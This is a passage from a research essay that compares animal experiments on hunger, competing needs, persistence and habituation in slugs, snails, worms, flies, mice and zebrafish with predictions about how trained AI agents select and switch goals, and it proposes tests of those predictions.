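Hermis made up 23.1 per cent of the prey, so Cyberslug was selective only with both mechanisms on. Learning alone made no difference, presumably because a slug that never fills up always has enough appetite to approach, whatever it has learned. In an arena with only Flabs, the complete model still ate about 53 per run, when it was close to starving.

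Much of the model's agreement with real slugs is unsurprising, since the programmers adjusted its constants over many trials. They also chose the threshold of 0.245, gave noxious prey a bad value without modelling pain, and wrote an equation for the switch that nobody has found in the animal. The dependence of learning on satiation is more informative, because they did not write it into any single equation. It also suggests testing whether a trained agent that has learned which objects are bad will still collect them all if it has no satiation signal.

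### Hunger and food in separate neurons

The pond snail searches for food by making exploratory bites at its surroundings. Crossley, Staras and Kemenes (2016), in *A two-neuron system for adaptive goal-directed decision-making in Lymnaea*, tested whether one exploratory bite led to another bite within six seconds. When they placed lettuce in the snail's mouth during the first bite, every snail went on biting, however recently it had eaten. Without food, well-fed snails followed only 15 per cent of their exploratory bites with another. Snails that had gone without food for a day made more exploratory bites, and after four days they also made many more follow-up bites.

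A type of neuron called N3t carries the effect of hunger. It fires steadily and inhibits the feeding network. In isolated nervous systems from hungry snails it fired more slowly, which makes it easier for the network to start a bite. After a bite, its firing rose in nervous systems from snails starved for one day and fell in those from snails starved for four. To test whether this drop matters, Crossley and colleagues silenced N3t just after a bite in the nervous systems from the one-day snails, and more bites followed. A milder interruption of N3t's firing produced more bites only if it came within about 3.5 seconds of the end of the first bite.

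A different type of neuron, vTN, signals the presence of food. The researchers found it by searching for neurons that responded when they touched the radula, the snail's toothed tongue. A plastic point in the mouth prompted another bite as quickly as lettuce did, while lettuce juice took much longer, which showed that touch was the important cue. Making vTN fire started feeding cycles, and silencing it reduced the number that a touch could trigger. N3t kept firing as before when vTN fired, so the food signal overcomes the inhibition without removing it.

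In *Pleurobranchaea*, hunger and food signals together excite the feeding network, and their combined effect determines how the animal responds to a smell. In *Lymnaea*, hunger changes how long the animal keeps searching for food but not what it does once food is in its mouth. A tester who only watches an agent take a reward it has been handed could therefore miss satiation that would show up in how hard the agent searches.

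Memory can also affect feeding through its own neural pathway. *Interneuronal mechanisms for learning-induced switch in a sensory response* describes a snail neuron called PlB that suppresses feeding when experimenters make it fire and releases feeding when they reduce its firing. After the snail has learned to associate sugar with something unpleasant, sugar on the lips makes PlB fire faster, which suppresses feeding.

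### Opposing signals in the worm

*C. elegans* alternates between roaming, in which it travels quickly across a patch of bacteria, and dwelling, in which it moves slowly and feeds in a small area. Each state can last minutes. *Serotonin and the neuropeptide PDF initiate and extend opposing behavioral states in C. elegans* (Flavell et al., 2013) found that serotonin promotes dwelling and that PDF, a small signalling protein, promotes roaming. Worms dwell less when mutations disrupt serotonin signalling and roam less when mutations disrupt PDF signalling. These mutations show that the signals matter, but because they affect the worm throughout its life, they cannot show when the signals act.

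In *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, Ji, Flavell and colleagues (2021) recorded the activity of many neurons at once in freely moving worms. Each state had its own pattern of activity. They combined the recordings with mutations and found that the two signalling systems inhibit each other, which keeps the patterns distinct and makes them last. They also identified a neuron that passes information about food odours to both systems, so a change in the surroundings can still end a state.

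This is a biological version of the mutual inhibition that produces long bouts of eating and drinking in a simple model. It supports the persistence prediction for agents whose training has produced a similar mechanism. But the worm's two states are for finding and exploiting the same food, so their persistence does not show how an animal divides its time between different needs.

### Feeding and courtship in flies

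In *A neuronal mechanism controlling the choice between feeding and sexual behaviors*, Cheriyamkunnel, Rose and colleagues (2021) kept male fruit flies away from females and starved some of them for 24 hours. They then offered each male sugar and a headless female, which barely moves but still attracts courtship. They scored each group's preference from −1 for feeding to +1 for courtship. Fed males scored about +0.7 and starved males −0.8. The starved males ate for four and a half minutes on average, and most then courted the female.

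Hunger alone did not reduce courtship, since starved males courted as much as fed ones when no food was available. When the only food was a sweet sugar that flies cannot digest, starved males' score rose from −0.9 to +0.1. Recent mating shifted the choice toward feeding. After three hours without food, males that had not mated scored +0.2, while those that had just mated scored −0.9. The choice depended on both needs and on what was available, which matches the prediction that the needs have no fixed ranking.

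The researchers traced part of the mechanism to tyramine, a neuromodulator whose level in the brain was 30 per cent lower in starved males. Fed males that could not make tyramine mostly preferred to feed, so it seems to act as a satiety signal. To find out where tyramine acts, the researchers blocked the output of neurons that carry its receptors. Starved males then scored close to zero instead of strongly preferring food. When the researchers warmed fed males to activate the same neurons, the score fell from +0.9 to −0.5.

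In recordings of calcium, which rises when neurons are active, tyramine reduced activity in a small group of these feeding neurons in starved flies and increased it in P1 neurons, which start courtship. Eating sugar had the opposite effects. A single satiety signal can therefore favor courtship over feeding by acting on both groups of neurons. Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues applied tyramine directly to the brain, which shows that the neurons can respond to it, but the amounts may not match what they normally receive. The genetic experiments partly address this weakness, because reducing one type of tyramine receptor in the feeding neurons also made fed males choose food.

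P1 neurons belong to a larger group called pC1. *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* (Jiang and Pan, 2022) describes experiments that used flashes of light to make some of these neurons fire in males. Below 20 flashes a second, the males attacked other males but did not court. Above 30, they courted while the light was on and attacked after it went off. The simplest reading is that the group's level of activity selects the behaviour, with a weak state producing fighting and a strong one courtship. But the group may instead contain separate neurons for each behaviour. In one experiment, activating about two pairs of neurons produced only attacks, while activating about five pairs produced both behaviours.

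### The shared-state prediction

Experiments on the slug are the main reason to expect the shared-state prediction to hold, meaning that a common internal state selects an agent's goals. Raising the excitation of the slug's feeding network reversed its response to a nerve stimulus that carried no particular information about food, and serotonin weakened or reversed its avoidance of noxious taurine. The network's level of excitation thus altered responses to both attractive and unpleasant stimuli.

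An agent might need to eat and be able to reach some of its food only by crossing damaging ground. A researcher could show it the same scene at several levels of hunger and look for a pattern of activations that grows with hunger. Finding one would prove little, because an agent that can observe its own energy level will probably represent that level somewhere in its network. The researcher would then have to add the pattern to the network's activations while the agent is full, without changing what it observes. If a shared state controls both food-seeking and tolerance of damage, the agent should go for food and also accept more damage. Steering the food channel should leave its response to damage unchanged if the two have separate channels.

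The slug experiments involve only one need, so they cannot show whether hunger and thirst would share a state. Experiments on flies provide evidence on both sides. *Coupled Sensing of Hunger and Thirst Signals Balances Sugar and Water Consumption* (Jourjine et al., 2016) identified four neurons that, when activated, made flies consume more sugar and less water. Silencing them had the reverse effect. Recordings showed that the neurons respond both to a hormone that signals hunger and to the concentration of the body's fluids. Their activity level therefore selects between two goals, but it can represent only the balance between the needs. A fly that is very hungry and very thirsty might have the same level as one that needs nothing, so something else must distinguish the two states.

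Other circuits in the fly keep needs separate. Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues cite work in which hungry and thirsty flies relied on different groups of dopamine neurons when they used memories to look for food or water. Hunger alone also acts in several places. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, explain that it strengthens the fly's response to sugar and weakens its response to bitter tastes through different chemical signals. The response to sugar changes within six hours without food, but the response to bitter tastes changes only after at least a day. This delay protects the fly from eating something poisonous before it has to. Hunger also makes flies move around more, but the neurons that cause this are not needed for hungry flies to eat more.

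These findings count against a strict version of the prediction, in which one level replaces all the separate channels. They better fit a looser version, in which a common signal can reach separate circuits and affect each in its own way. For example, insulin, a general signal of satiety, acts on both the attractive and the aversive pathways for smelling vinegar, and tyramine acts on feeding and courtship neurons. In an agent built like this, steering close to the source of the signal should change several behaviours, while steering further along should change only one, so a researcher who tried a single place could easily come to the wrong conclusion.

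Briefly activating the pC1 neurons can leave a male fly more aggressive for about ten minutes, but Devineni and Scaplen report that the neurons do not stay active for that long, so other neurons further along must maintain the state. Similarly, if steering one part of a network persistently changes an agent's goals, the changed state may be stored in another part. The strength of the intervention also matters. When Hirayama and colleagues gave slugs about twenty times the effective dose of serotonin, the animals lay seemingly paralysed for most of an hour and did not respond to food. An agent that stops pursuing a goal under strong steering may likewise be unable to do much of anything.

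There is also less reason to expect a shared state in a trained network than in an animal. Jiang and Pan point out that if every behaviour directly inhibits every other, n behaviours need n(n − 1) connections, while a central node linked to each needs only 2n. Ten behaviours would need 90 connections without the central node and 20 with it. An animal has to grow and maintain its connections, so it benefits from needing fewer. Most artificial networks begin training with dense connections, and ordinary training does not reward using fewer.

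## Choice experiments in whole animals

Experiments on identified neurons seldom show how an animal divides its time when several needs are urgent at once. For *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, Ladd and Simpson (2025) filmed male fruit flies that could clean themselves, eat or court. They wanted to know whether flies have an absolute hierarchy of needs, like the one the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed for people in 1943. If so, a fly with two needs should deal with the more important one before starting on the other.

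The researchers shook the flies in a chamber with yellow dust to make them groom. They gave them water but no food for 24 hours to make them hungry. They then put each male in a well 16 millimetres across, with a plug of food, a virgin female or both, and scored the first five minutes of film frame by frame. Each condition had ten males.

Most dusty males with no other need groomed for 60 to 80 per cent of the time, and most clean, starved males with food ate for 20 to 80 per cent. Most males that were both dusty and starved groomed for 40 to 70 per cent of the time and ate for 5 to 45 per cent, alternating between the two without finishing either. Males also alternated between grooming and courting, and between courting and feeding. The table gives the average length of a bout in seconds.

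| Behaviour | No competition | Dust added | Food added | Female added | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 12.5 | – | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Feeding | 13.6 | 6.3 | – | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Courting | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | – | 0.6 |

Competition shortened grooming bouts the least. When dust, food and a female were all present, only 60 per cent of the males ate, and none sang to the female with his wings, which is the clearest sign of courtship. Ladd and Simpson call this a soft hierarchy, with grooming first, then feeding, then courting. The order may partly reflect opportunity, because the dust stimulates the fly from the start, while the fly has to find the food and pursue the female. Ladd and Simpson think this matters little in such a small well. Ancestry also affects the order. In a test with all three options and 20 males from each of two strains, one strain groomed more than the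 other, and its bouts were twice as long.

Ladd and Simpson also looked for neurons that govern choice in general. Disturbing such neurons should alter choice in all three pairings. They silenced and activated several groups of neurons that release or respond to neuromodulators, and silenced the mushroom bodies, a brain region involved in learning about smells. Silencing neurons that produce the signalling protein leucokinin reduced feeding, and activating them reduced grooming, but both effects occurred even when the fly had no alternative to choose. None of the manipulations altered choice in all three pairings.

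In a draft released in May 2025, Ladd and Simpson suggested that a separate circuit might determine the choice in each pairing of behaviours. In the published paper, they say only that they have neither confirmed nor excluded a common centre. Their caution is justified because they tested few groups of neurons and did so in the strain that grooms most, where a modest shift towards feeding or courting would be hard to see. The result is therefore weak evidence against the shared-state prediction.

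### The no-fixed-ranking prediction

The draft also reports that flies groomed less when they were hungry and food was present, but neither hunger nor food alone reduced grooming. "Grooming before feeding" therefore describes a fed fly well but a starved one only in part. The males that Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues tested went further and reversed their preference between food and a female after a day without food.

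The prediction that goals have no fixed ranking extends this pattern to trained agents. An agent would contradict it by putting the same goal first at every level of need, even though switching would have increased its reward in training. If switching never increased reward in training, a fixed ranking would not be surprising.

To confirm the prediction, the same agent must reverse its choice as its need changes, taking food at one level of hunger and water at another, and must do so more than once. Alternation alone is not enough, because an agent that chose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of taking food, would also alternate. Differences between agents don't count either, since two agents could have different fixed rankings, as two strains of fly might. The maze agents of Brown and Young had nearly fixed rankings, but only under one condition. The natural next experiment would give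 such agents a need that rises and falls, and then offer them the same pairs of objects again.

### Consistent choices in worms

An animal whose priorities change with its needs may still choose consistently while its needs stay the same. Economists have a test for this kind of consistency. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

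Tuesday's basket would have cost only $7 on Monday, so the shopper could have bought it with an extra apple but chose something else. Monday's basket would also have cost only $7 on Tuesday. If more fruit is always better, the shopper prefers each basket to the other, which no stable set of preferences allows. The choices would be consistent if the shopper had bought 6 apples and 1 orange on Monday, and 1 apple and 6 oranges on Tuesday, because each basket would have cost $13 on the other day.

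The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of choices. If someone has chosen A over B and B over C, they must not choose C when A would have cost less. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function fits them, meaning that every basket can be given a score so that the chooser always takes the highest-scoring basket within the budget.

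Katzen, Chung and colleagues, in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied this test to worms. They clamped each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, one of which supports faster growth. The worm could swing its head freely between the streams, and electrodes recorded each contraction of its throat as it swallowed. Food density took the place of price, since a worm needs twice as many swallows to get the same amount of food from a stream half as dense. Each swallow from one stream also meant one fewer from the other.

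The researchers tested seven pairs of food densities on two groups of worms, one with experience of both foods and one with none. The worms generally favoured the better food, but ate mostly the poorer one when the better one was dilute enough. The average choices of both groups satisfied the axiom.

Random choices would pass this test 87 per cent of the time, so Katzen and colleagues also used a harder one. They fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict choices at eleven pairs of prices, where random choices would pass only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not test the worms' actual choices this way. Each worm also faced only one pair of densities, so the results show consistency only in group averages, which may not hold for any individual.

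Even a perfect score would not show that the worm represents utility. Katzen and colleagues prove that a very simple rule always passes: the worm spends a larger share of its swallows in a stream as that stream becomes denser relative to the other. Suppose it divides its swallows in proportion to density. With the better food at density 1 and the poorer at 2, a third of its swallows go to the better food, and for each swallow in its budget it gets 1/3 of a unit of the better food and 4/3 of the poorer. With the densities reversed, it gets 4/3 and 1/3. Under the first densities, the second meal would have taken

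(4/3) ÷ 1 + (1/3) ÷ 2 = 1.5

times as many swallows as the worm had. It did not turn down a meal that it could have afforded, so the two choices do not conflict.

The general proof works the same way. Two choices can contradict each other only if the better food is denser in one condition and the poorer food is denser in the other. A contradiction would then require the worm to eat less of the better food when that food is denser, but the rule makes the worm eat more of it. The worm can therefore choose consistently without comparing two meals or giving either a score.

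The worms' behaviour fits such a rule. They swallowed at nearly the same rate in both streams, and their preference came from how long the head stayed in each. The researchers propose that sensory neurons produce this bias by extending some head bends and cutting others short. They recorded from one food-sensing neuron, AWC, and found that its activity matched neither the utility of the worm's choices nor the value of the food. But AWC is only one of 12 pairs of neurons that respond to food, so other neurons could still represent utility.

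It is also unclear what the worms would be maximising. If they were maximising total food, intake of the better food or growth rate, they should have fed from only one stream in nearly every condition, but they usually ate from both. They may benefit from variety, or they may be unable to stop swinging their heads. A trained agent that satisfied GARP would pose the same problem. Its consistency would help researchers predict its choices in similar conditions, but they would have to look inside the network to find out whether it computes a score.

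Satisfying GARP is compatible with the prediction that there is no fixed ranking. Katzen and colleagues limited each trial to 12 minutes partly so that the worms would not fill up and change their preferences. A trained agent could likewise satisfy GARP at each level of hunger and still have different preferences when hungry and when full.

### Effort and expectation

Worms also discount food that takes more effort to eat. In 2025 experimenters used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which had the same nutrient content as normal bacteria but required more swallowing. They put the two kinds in opposite arms of a T-shaped maze. At equal densities, slightly more worms ended up on the normal bacteria. When the filaments were one and a half times as dense, the worms were indifferent, and when they were twice as dense, the worms preferred them. The extra effort therefore reduced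 the value of the food by a third. As this ratio predicted, the worms were also indifferent at two other pairs of densities.

A simpler process than weighing benefits against drawbacks may produce these choices. Worms entered both kinds of patch at the same rate but left the filaments sooner, so they did not need to compare the arms of the maze. Experimenters can give a language model a similar trade-off by attaching a penalty to the option that earns the most points, but they should be equally careful about inferring from its choice that it compared the options.

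In *Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what worms do when they reach food. They filmed 443 worms for an hour each among small patches of bacteria, varying the density of the bacteria between groups of worms. On patches about as dense as their usual food, worms settled almost at once. On patches of medium density, they made between 5 and 19 brief visits on average before they stayed to eat. They did this even when there was only one patch, leaving it and finding it again. Worms that left a patch had often slowed sharply at its edge, so they had evidently noticed the food.

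The researchers modelled the probability of staying as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where

s = b₀ + b₁ × density of this patch + b₂ × time since leaving the last meal − b₃ × density of the previous patch − b₄ × density of the last patch eaten

The constants b₁ to b₄ all came out positive. A worm was more likely to accept a patch if the patch was dense or the worm had gone longer without food, and less likely if it had recently met a better patch. Time without food is only an indirect measure of hunger, but worms that had gone three hours without food accepted patches straight away.

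A worm may therefore accept or refuse the same patch, depending on its need and its recent past. This fits the satiation prediction and counts against Sennesh and Ramstead's view that the worm's movements reflect only the current stimulus. A slowly fading trace of recent food could explain the effect, so it doesn't show that worms plan. Because recent history matters, a tester comparing an agent's choices at two levels of hunger should give the agent the same recent history in both.

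### Devaluing the outcome

A worm that leaves poor food early may have no idea what its movements will achieve. Psychologists test for such knowledge by changing the value of an outcome after the animal has learned how to get it. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea and returned the animals to the lever with no food available, so that they could not learn afresh that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Animals with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing because they expected the food. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals with long training keep pressing, so the action has become a habit.

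An experimenter can also devalue food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank freely of either the flavour they had worked for or a different one, and then could press the lever. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They had drunk similar amounts in both cases, so fullness alone cannot explain the difference. In a companion test, the experimenter cuts the link between action and outcome by delivering food just as often when the animal does nothing. An animal that presses to get food should then stop.

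Some insects pass a related test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes crickets that went without water for three days and were then given an odour together with water four times. The next day, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer preferred the odour, although they were still able and willing to explore smells. After extended training, crickets kept the preference even when they had drunk their fill. If thirst simply switched on the approach to any odour that had come with water, more training should not have removed the effect of thirst. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports a similar loss of preference in crickets that had learned an odour from another cricket. Honeybees also respond less to an odour that signals sugar after experimenters have paired the sugar with bitter quinine.

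In such conditioning, however, the insect receives the water or sugar with the odour, without having to perform a particular action. The insects' response depends on the outcome's current value to them, but the experiments do not show that they know what their actions cause. The slug, worm and fly experiments on competing needs do not test for this knowledge either. They are evidence that these animals have goals in the broad sense, but leave open whether the animals meet the stricter definition that Abel and Ho use.

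Experimenters could run the devaluation test on trained agents if they kept the weights fixed. An agent might learn to open a door to reach a fruit, discover in a separate room that the fruit has become harmful, and then return to the door, which no longer has any fruit behind it. If it opens the door less often than an agent that found a different fruit harmful, the discovery must have affected its choice through its activations or its record of past observations. Further training before the agent returns to the door would spoil the test because it could change the agent's response to the door directly.

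### Hungry and thirsty mice

The best evidence on persistence comes from a vertebrate, the mouse. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) made mice both hungry and thirsty and held their heads in front of two spouts within equal reach. When an odour signalled that a reward was available, the mouse's first lick determined whether it got liquid food or water. The analysis covered 22 sessions of hundreds of trials each, from 15 mice.

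The mice chose the same reward, food or water, many times in a row, switched suddenly to the other, and later switched back. Mice with a fixed hierarchy of needs would have satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, and mice that always served the larger need would have evened the two out and then alternated regularly. The researchers measured each need by how much food or water the mouse went on to take before it stopped. When the needs were roughly balanced, the mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Greater thirst made it more likely to choose water, but its last choice predicted the next one better than its needs did.

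Bout lengths roughly fit a process with a constant 6 per cent chance of switching at each choice. Such a process would give bouts of about 16 choices on average, though many would be very short and about one in twelve would exceed 40.

Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the state of the brain moves like a ball on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Greater hunger deepens the food hollow, and eating makes it shallower. The ball tends to roll downhill, but random pushes occasionally carry it over the ridge between the hollows. The mouse's choice depends on where the ball is when the odour arrives. The mouse's needs therefore affect how likely it is to switch between food and water, but they don't determine exactly when it switches.

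The researchers tested the causal part of this account by using light to activate thirst neurons in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The same stimulation sometimes made a mouse switch to water and sometimes had no visible effect. After a switch, mice often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In recordings from other sessions, about a fifth of neurons carried information about the next choice before the odour arrived, and this activity was less informative just before a switch, as the model predicts. In the model, "noise" means any fast activity unrelated to hunger or thirst, so some switches may have definite causes that nobody measured.

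These results support the persistence prediction in a demanding case. With both spouts within reach, the mice saved no walking by staying with one, yet they did not alternate at every mouthful as a simple homeostatic agent would. Their persistence must come from something inside them, though evolution may have favoured it because food and water are usually far apart. The flies' bouts of a few seconds are also consistent with the prediction, which requires only that the current activity help predict the next one once the needs are known, however short the bouts.

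The mouse experiments also suggest a more specific test. When testing a trained agent with food and water side by side, an experimenter could keep its needs nearly balanced and plot the lengths of its bouts. Simple mutual inhibition produces bouts of similar length, whereas switching driven by noise produces many short bouts and a few very long ones.

In an artificial agent, the randomness may come only from how it picks actions, since many policies assign probabilities to actions and then draw one at random. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with the agent always taking its most probable action. If the long bouts remain but the irregular switches disappear, the network produces the persistence and the random draws caused the switches.

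## Habituation experiments, and whether trained networks habituate

The choice experiments changed an animal's needs or options. An animal's response can also change when both stay the same, because a stimulus is repeated. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when something disturbs the water, and contracting interferes with its feeding. If mild disturbances continue, it resumes feeding. *Habituation as optimal filtering* uses this example to explain why habituation is useful. A defensive response interrupts other activities, so an organism should make one only if the stimulus signals a threat.

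Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated harmless stimulus that is not caused by tired muscles or senses. It matters to motivation because it determines which stimuli can still interrupt what an animal is doing. In McFarland and Sibly's model, it would weaken one candidate for control of the muscles without changing the animal's needs. A snail that at first stopped feeding when touched might keep eating after many touches, and an observer could easily mistake this for greater hunger.

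### Telling habituation from fatigue

Thompson and Spencer set out nine criteria for habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues, in *Habituation revisited* (2009), substantially changed only a few and added a tenth, on habituation that can last for days or weeks. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026), treat only two as necessary: the response declines with repetition, and it recovers when the stimulus stops. But a tired muscle also weakens with use and recovers with rest. The table gives tests that better distinguish habituation from muscle fatigue. Its last column assumes that each response tires the muscles in proportion to its vigour.

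| Test | Habituation | Simple fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Give the stimuli closer together | Faster or deeper decline, then quicker recovery | Faster or deeper decline, then slower recovery |
| Use a weaker stimulus | Faster or deeper decline | Slower decline |
| Switch to a different stimulus that triggers the same movement | Strong response | Weak response |
| Give a strong, different stimulus, then the original one | Response to the original returns | Response to the original stays weak |

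The return of the response in the last row is called dishabituation. It is measured by the next response to the original stimulus, so a strong reaction to a new stimulus does not demonstrate it.

A response that declines faster when the stimulus is repeated more often is poor evidence of habituation by itself. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes flies that jumped at an odour, stopped after repeated trials and recovered fully about an hour later. They took more trials to stop when the trials were further apart. With longer gaps, the flies might have forgotten more between trials, or they might have been less tired.

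### Slugs, worms and fish

In the sea hare *Aplysia*, a touch to the siphon, a fleshy spout, makes the animal pull in its gill. Part of the circuit consists of synapses, or junctions, that connect sensory neurons directly to motor neurons. *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures* (Zhao, Wang and Martin, 2009) explains how to rebuild this connection in a dish. When experimenters stimulate the sensory neuron repeatedly at a low rate, it releases less transmitter and the motor neuron's response shrinks dramatically, according to *Decline in the Recovery from Synaptic Depression in Heavier Aplysia*. Serotonin restores the response, as does a shock to a nerve in preparations that keep more of the animal. A single synapse can therefore reproduce both the decline and something like dishabituation.

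A change in the sensory pathway doesn't account for all habituation in *Aplysia*. It fits the finding that habituation at one point on the siphon does not spread to another. But *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia* reports that habituation of siphon withdrawal to a touch on the tail seems to depend on neurons between the sensory and motor neurons, and that it requires inhibition.

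A tap on the side of its dish makes the worm *C. elegans* crawl backwards briefly. In 1990 Rankin, Beck and Chiba gave worms 40 taps, 10 or 60 seconds apart, and measured how far they reversed, counting no reversal as zero. Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues (2013) write in *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* that the distance fell, then returned to its starting level within a few minutes of rest. An electric shock to the agar made the worms reverse further at the next tap, so fatigue could not explain the decline. Experimenters now film 50 to 100 worms at a time through 45 taps. In *A MIG-15/JNK-1 MAP kinase cascade opposes RPM-1 signaling in synapse formation*, about 90 per cent of normal worms reversed at the first tap.

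In later experiments, worms that had habituated to taps still reversed normally, both spontaneously and in response to heat. These reversals use many of the same downstream neurons as reversals in response to taps, so the change that causes habituation is probably in the touch neurons or in their synapses with the next cells.

Mutant worms that lack one type of dopamine receptor stop responding to taps sooner than normal worms, but only when food is present. Dopamine neurons detect the texture of the bacteria that the worms eat, so their signal apparently keeps a normal worm responsive for longer while it is on food. How quickly a worm habituates to a disturbance therefore depends partly on what the disturbance would interrupt, in this case feeding.

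Larval zebrafish startle at sudden darkness, bending sharply and swimming off in a new direction. In *Distributed Plasticity Drives Visual Habituation Learning in Larval Zebrafish*, Randlett, Haesemeyer and colleagues (2019) gave 3,120 larvae four blocks of 60 dark flashes, one per minute, with about an hour of rest between blocks. After each rest the response returned almost to its maximum, then fell faster and further than before. Five hours after training, the larvae responded even less than in the last block. After 28 hours they had recovered considerably but still responded less than untrained larvae.

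The researchers checked for fatigue by testing other behaviour. Trained larvae swam spontaneously, reacted to taps and followed moving patterns at least as well as untrained ones, which ruled out a general failure of muscles or vision.

Randlett and colleagues also found that eight features of the startle habituated, several of them independently. How much a larva reduced its probability of responding did not predict how much it shortened its movements (correlation 0.01), but the duration and distance of the movements declined together (0.74). The drug haloperidol strengthened habituation of the delay before the movement but weakened habituation of its size. When the light dimmed by only 80 per cent, the probability of responding fell faster, as the criteria require, but the size of the bend declined much as before. Hinde's objection to single drives applies here too, since no single number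 describes how habituated a larva is.

### Weakening synapses and growing inhibition

In *Aplysia* and the worm, much of the evidence suggests that habituation comes from weaker excitatory synapses, which pass on less of the signal. In flies that habituate to smells and tastes, the signal still arrives, but inhibitory neurons become more effective at cancelling it. This second mechanism would make dishabituation simple, because removing the inhibition would restore the response.

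In *Functional and pharmacological analyses of visual habituation learning in larval zebrafish*, Lamiré, Haesemeyer and colleagues (2023) looked for growing inhibition in the dark-flash response. They recorded neurons across the brains of 34 larvae during 60 flashes and sorted the neurons into 12 classes. Most classes responded less as the flashes continued, three did not change and one responded more. When the team used a drug to block some of the receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, the larvae habituated much less but still reacted normally to the earliest flashes and to sound.

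When the researchers labelled the neurons that make GABA, few of them belonged to the class with growing responses. Inhibition therefore seems to be necessary, but it doesn't seem to work simply by that class releasing GABA and gradually silencing the rest. The synapses of inhibitory neurons may instead strengthen without the neurons firing more. The simpler mechanism may still apply to a related behaviour, escape from looming dark shapes. In *Neural circuits underlying habituation of visually evoked escape behaviors in larval zebrafish*, Fotowat and Engert (2023) found inhibitory neurons whose responses to these shapes did grow with repetition.

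The same distinction is worth testing in an artificial network. If the units that normally respond to a stimulus still do so after the agent has stopped reacting, something later in the network is suppressing the reaction. Steering that removes the suppression should then restore the reaction.

### Decline and recovery in numbers

Smart and colleagues show that a very simple system can decline and recover. It needs a memory of recent stimuli that fades, and a response that shrinks as the memory grows. In a version that moves in steps, the memory m starts at 0, each stimulus adds 1 to it, and it halves every minute. The response to a stimulus depends on the memory just before it:

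response = 1 / (1 + m)

| Stimulus | Response, one minute apart | Response, two minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Faster stimulation produces a deeper decline. In the one-minute series, the response to a sixth stimulus would be 0.51 at the usual time, but 0.89 after a four-minute rest. Dishabituation requires an extra rule. If a shock erases three-quarters of the memory just before the sixth stimulus, the response is 0.81.

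These equations would describe a tiring muscle equally well, with m as its tiredness. To produce stimulus specificity, the system needs a separate memory for each stimulus. Frequent stimulation also leaves a larger memory that takes longer to fade, so the system recovers more slowly, whereas animals often recover sooner. Smart and colleagues correct this by feeding the response into a second, slower memory. Frequent stimuli keep that response small, so little reaches the slow memory and recovery is quick.

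An electronic circuit built around a capacitor and a diode can habituate to voltage pulses. The decline and recovery of an agent's responses are therefore weak evidence that it resembles an animal in any deeper way.

### When training should produce habituation

The prediction about habituation is based on the animal experiments, but whether reward favours habituation in an agent depends on the environment it trains in.

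Suppose a foraging agent sees flashes that may signal a predator. It loses 1 unit of reward by hiding and 10 by failing to hide from a real predator, so hiding is worthwhile if the chance of a predator is above 1 in 10. The frequency of predators varies between episodes, and at the start of each episode every frequency is equally likely. After n flashes without a predator, the chance that the next one brings a predator is 1/(n + 2). As long as no predator appears, the agent should hide from the first eight flashes and ignore the tenth and all later ones. At the ninth, the two choices are equally good. If the loss from failing to hide is 100 instead of 10, the agent should hide from the first 98. The same reasoning may help explain why animals habituate slowly, or not at all, to intense stimuli.

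This calculation produces only the decline. Recovery is useful if predators can return during a quiet period, because the old evidence then becomes less reliable. Dishabituation is useful if a strong event tends to mean that conditions have changed. If flashes were always harmless in training, the agent would probably learn to ignore even the first one, leaving no response to habituate. A negative result counts against the prediction only if the agent had some form of memory and habituation would have increased its reward during training.

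### Changes in weights, state and text

An artificial network can respond less to a repeated input because training has changed its weights. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) describes habituation this way. Many reinforcement-learning methods update the agent with a prediction error, roughly the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. If the expectation starts at 0 and moves halfway to the reward each time, a repeated reward of 1 produces errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the next reward is missing, the error is −0.875. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) bases a measure of happiness on such differences and proves that the measure's expected value is zero once the agent knows its environment.

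The shrinking error resembles habituation but does not meet the recovery criterion. If the agent spends an hour elsewhere, its expectation stays at 0.875 and the next reward is no more surprising than before. The error is also a training signal, and the agent may seek the reward as strongly as before while the error shrinks.

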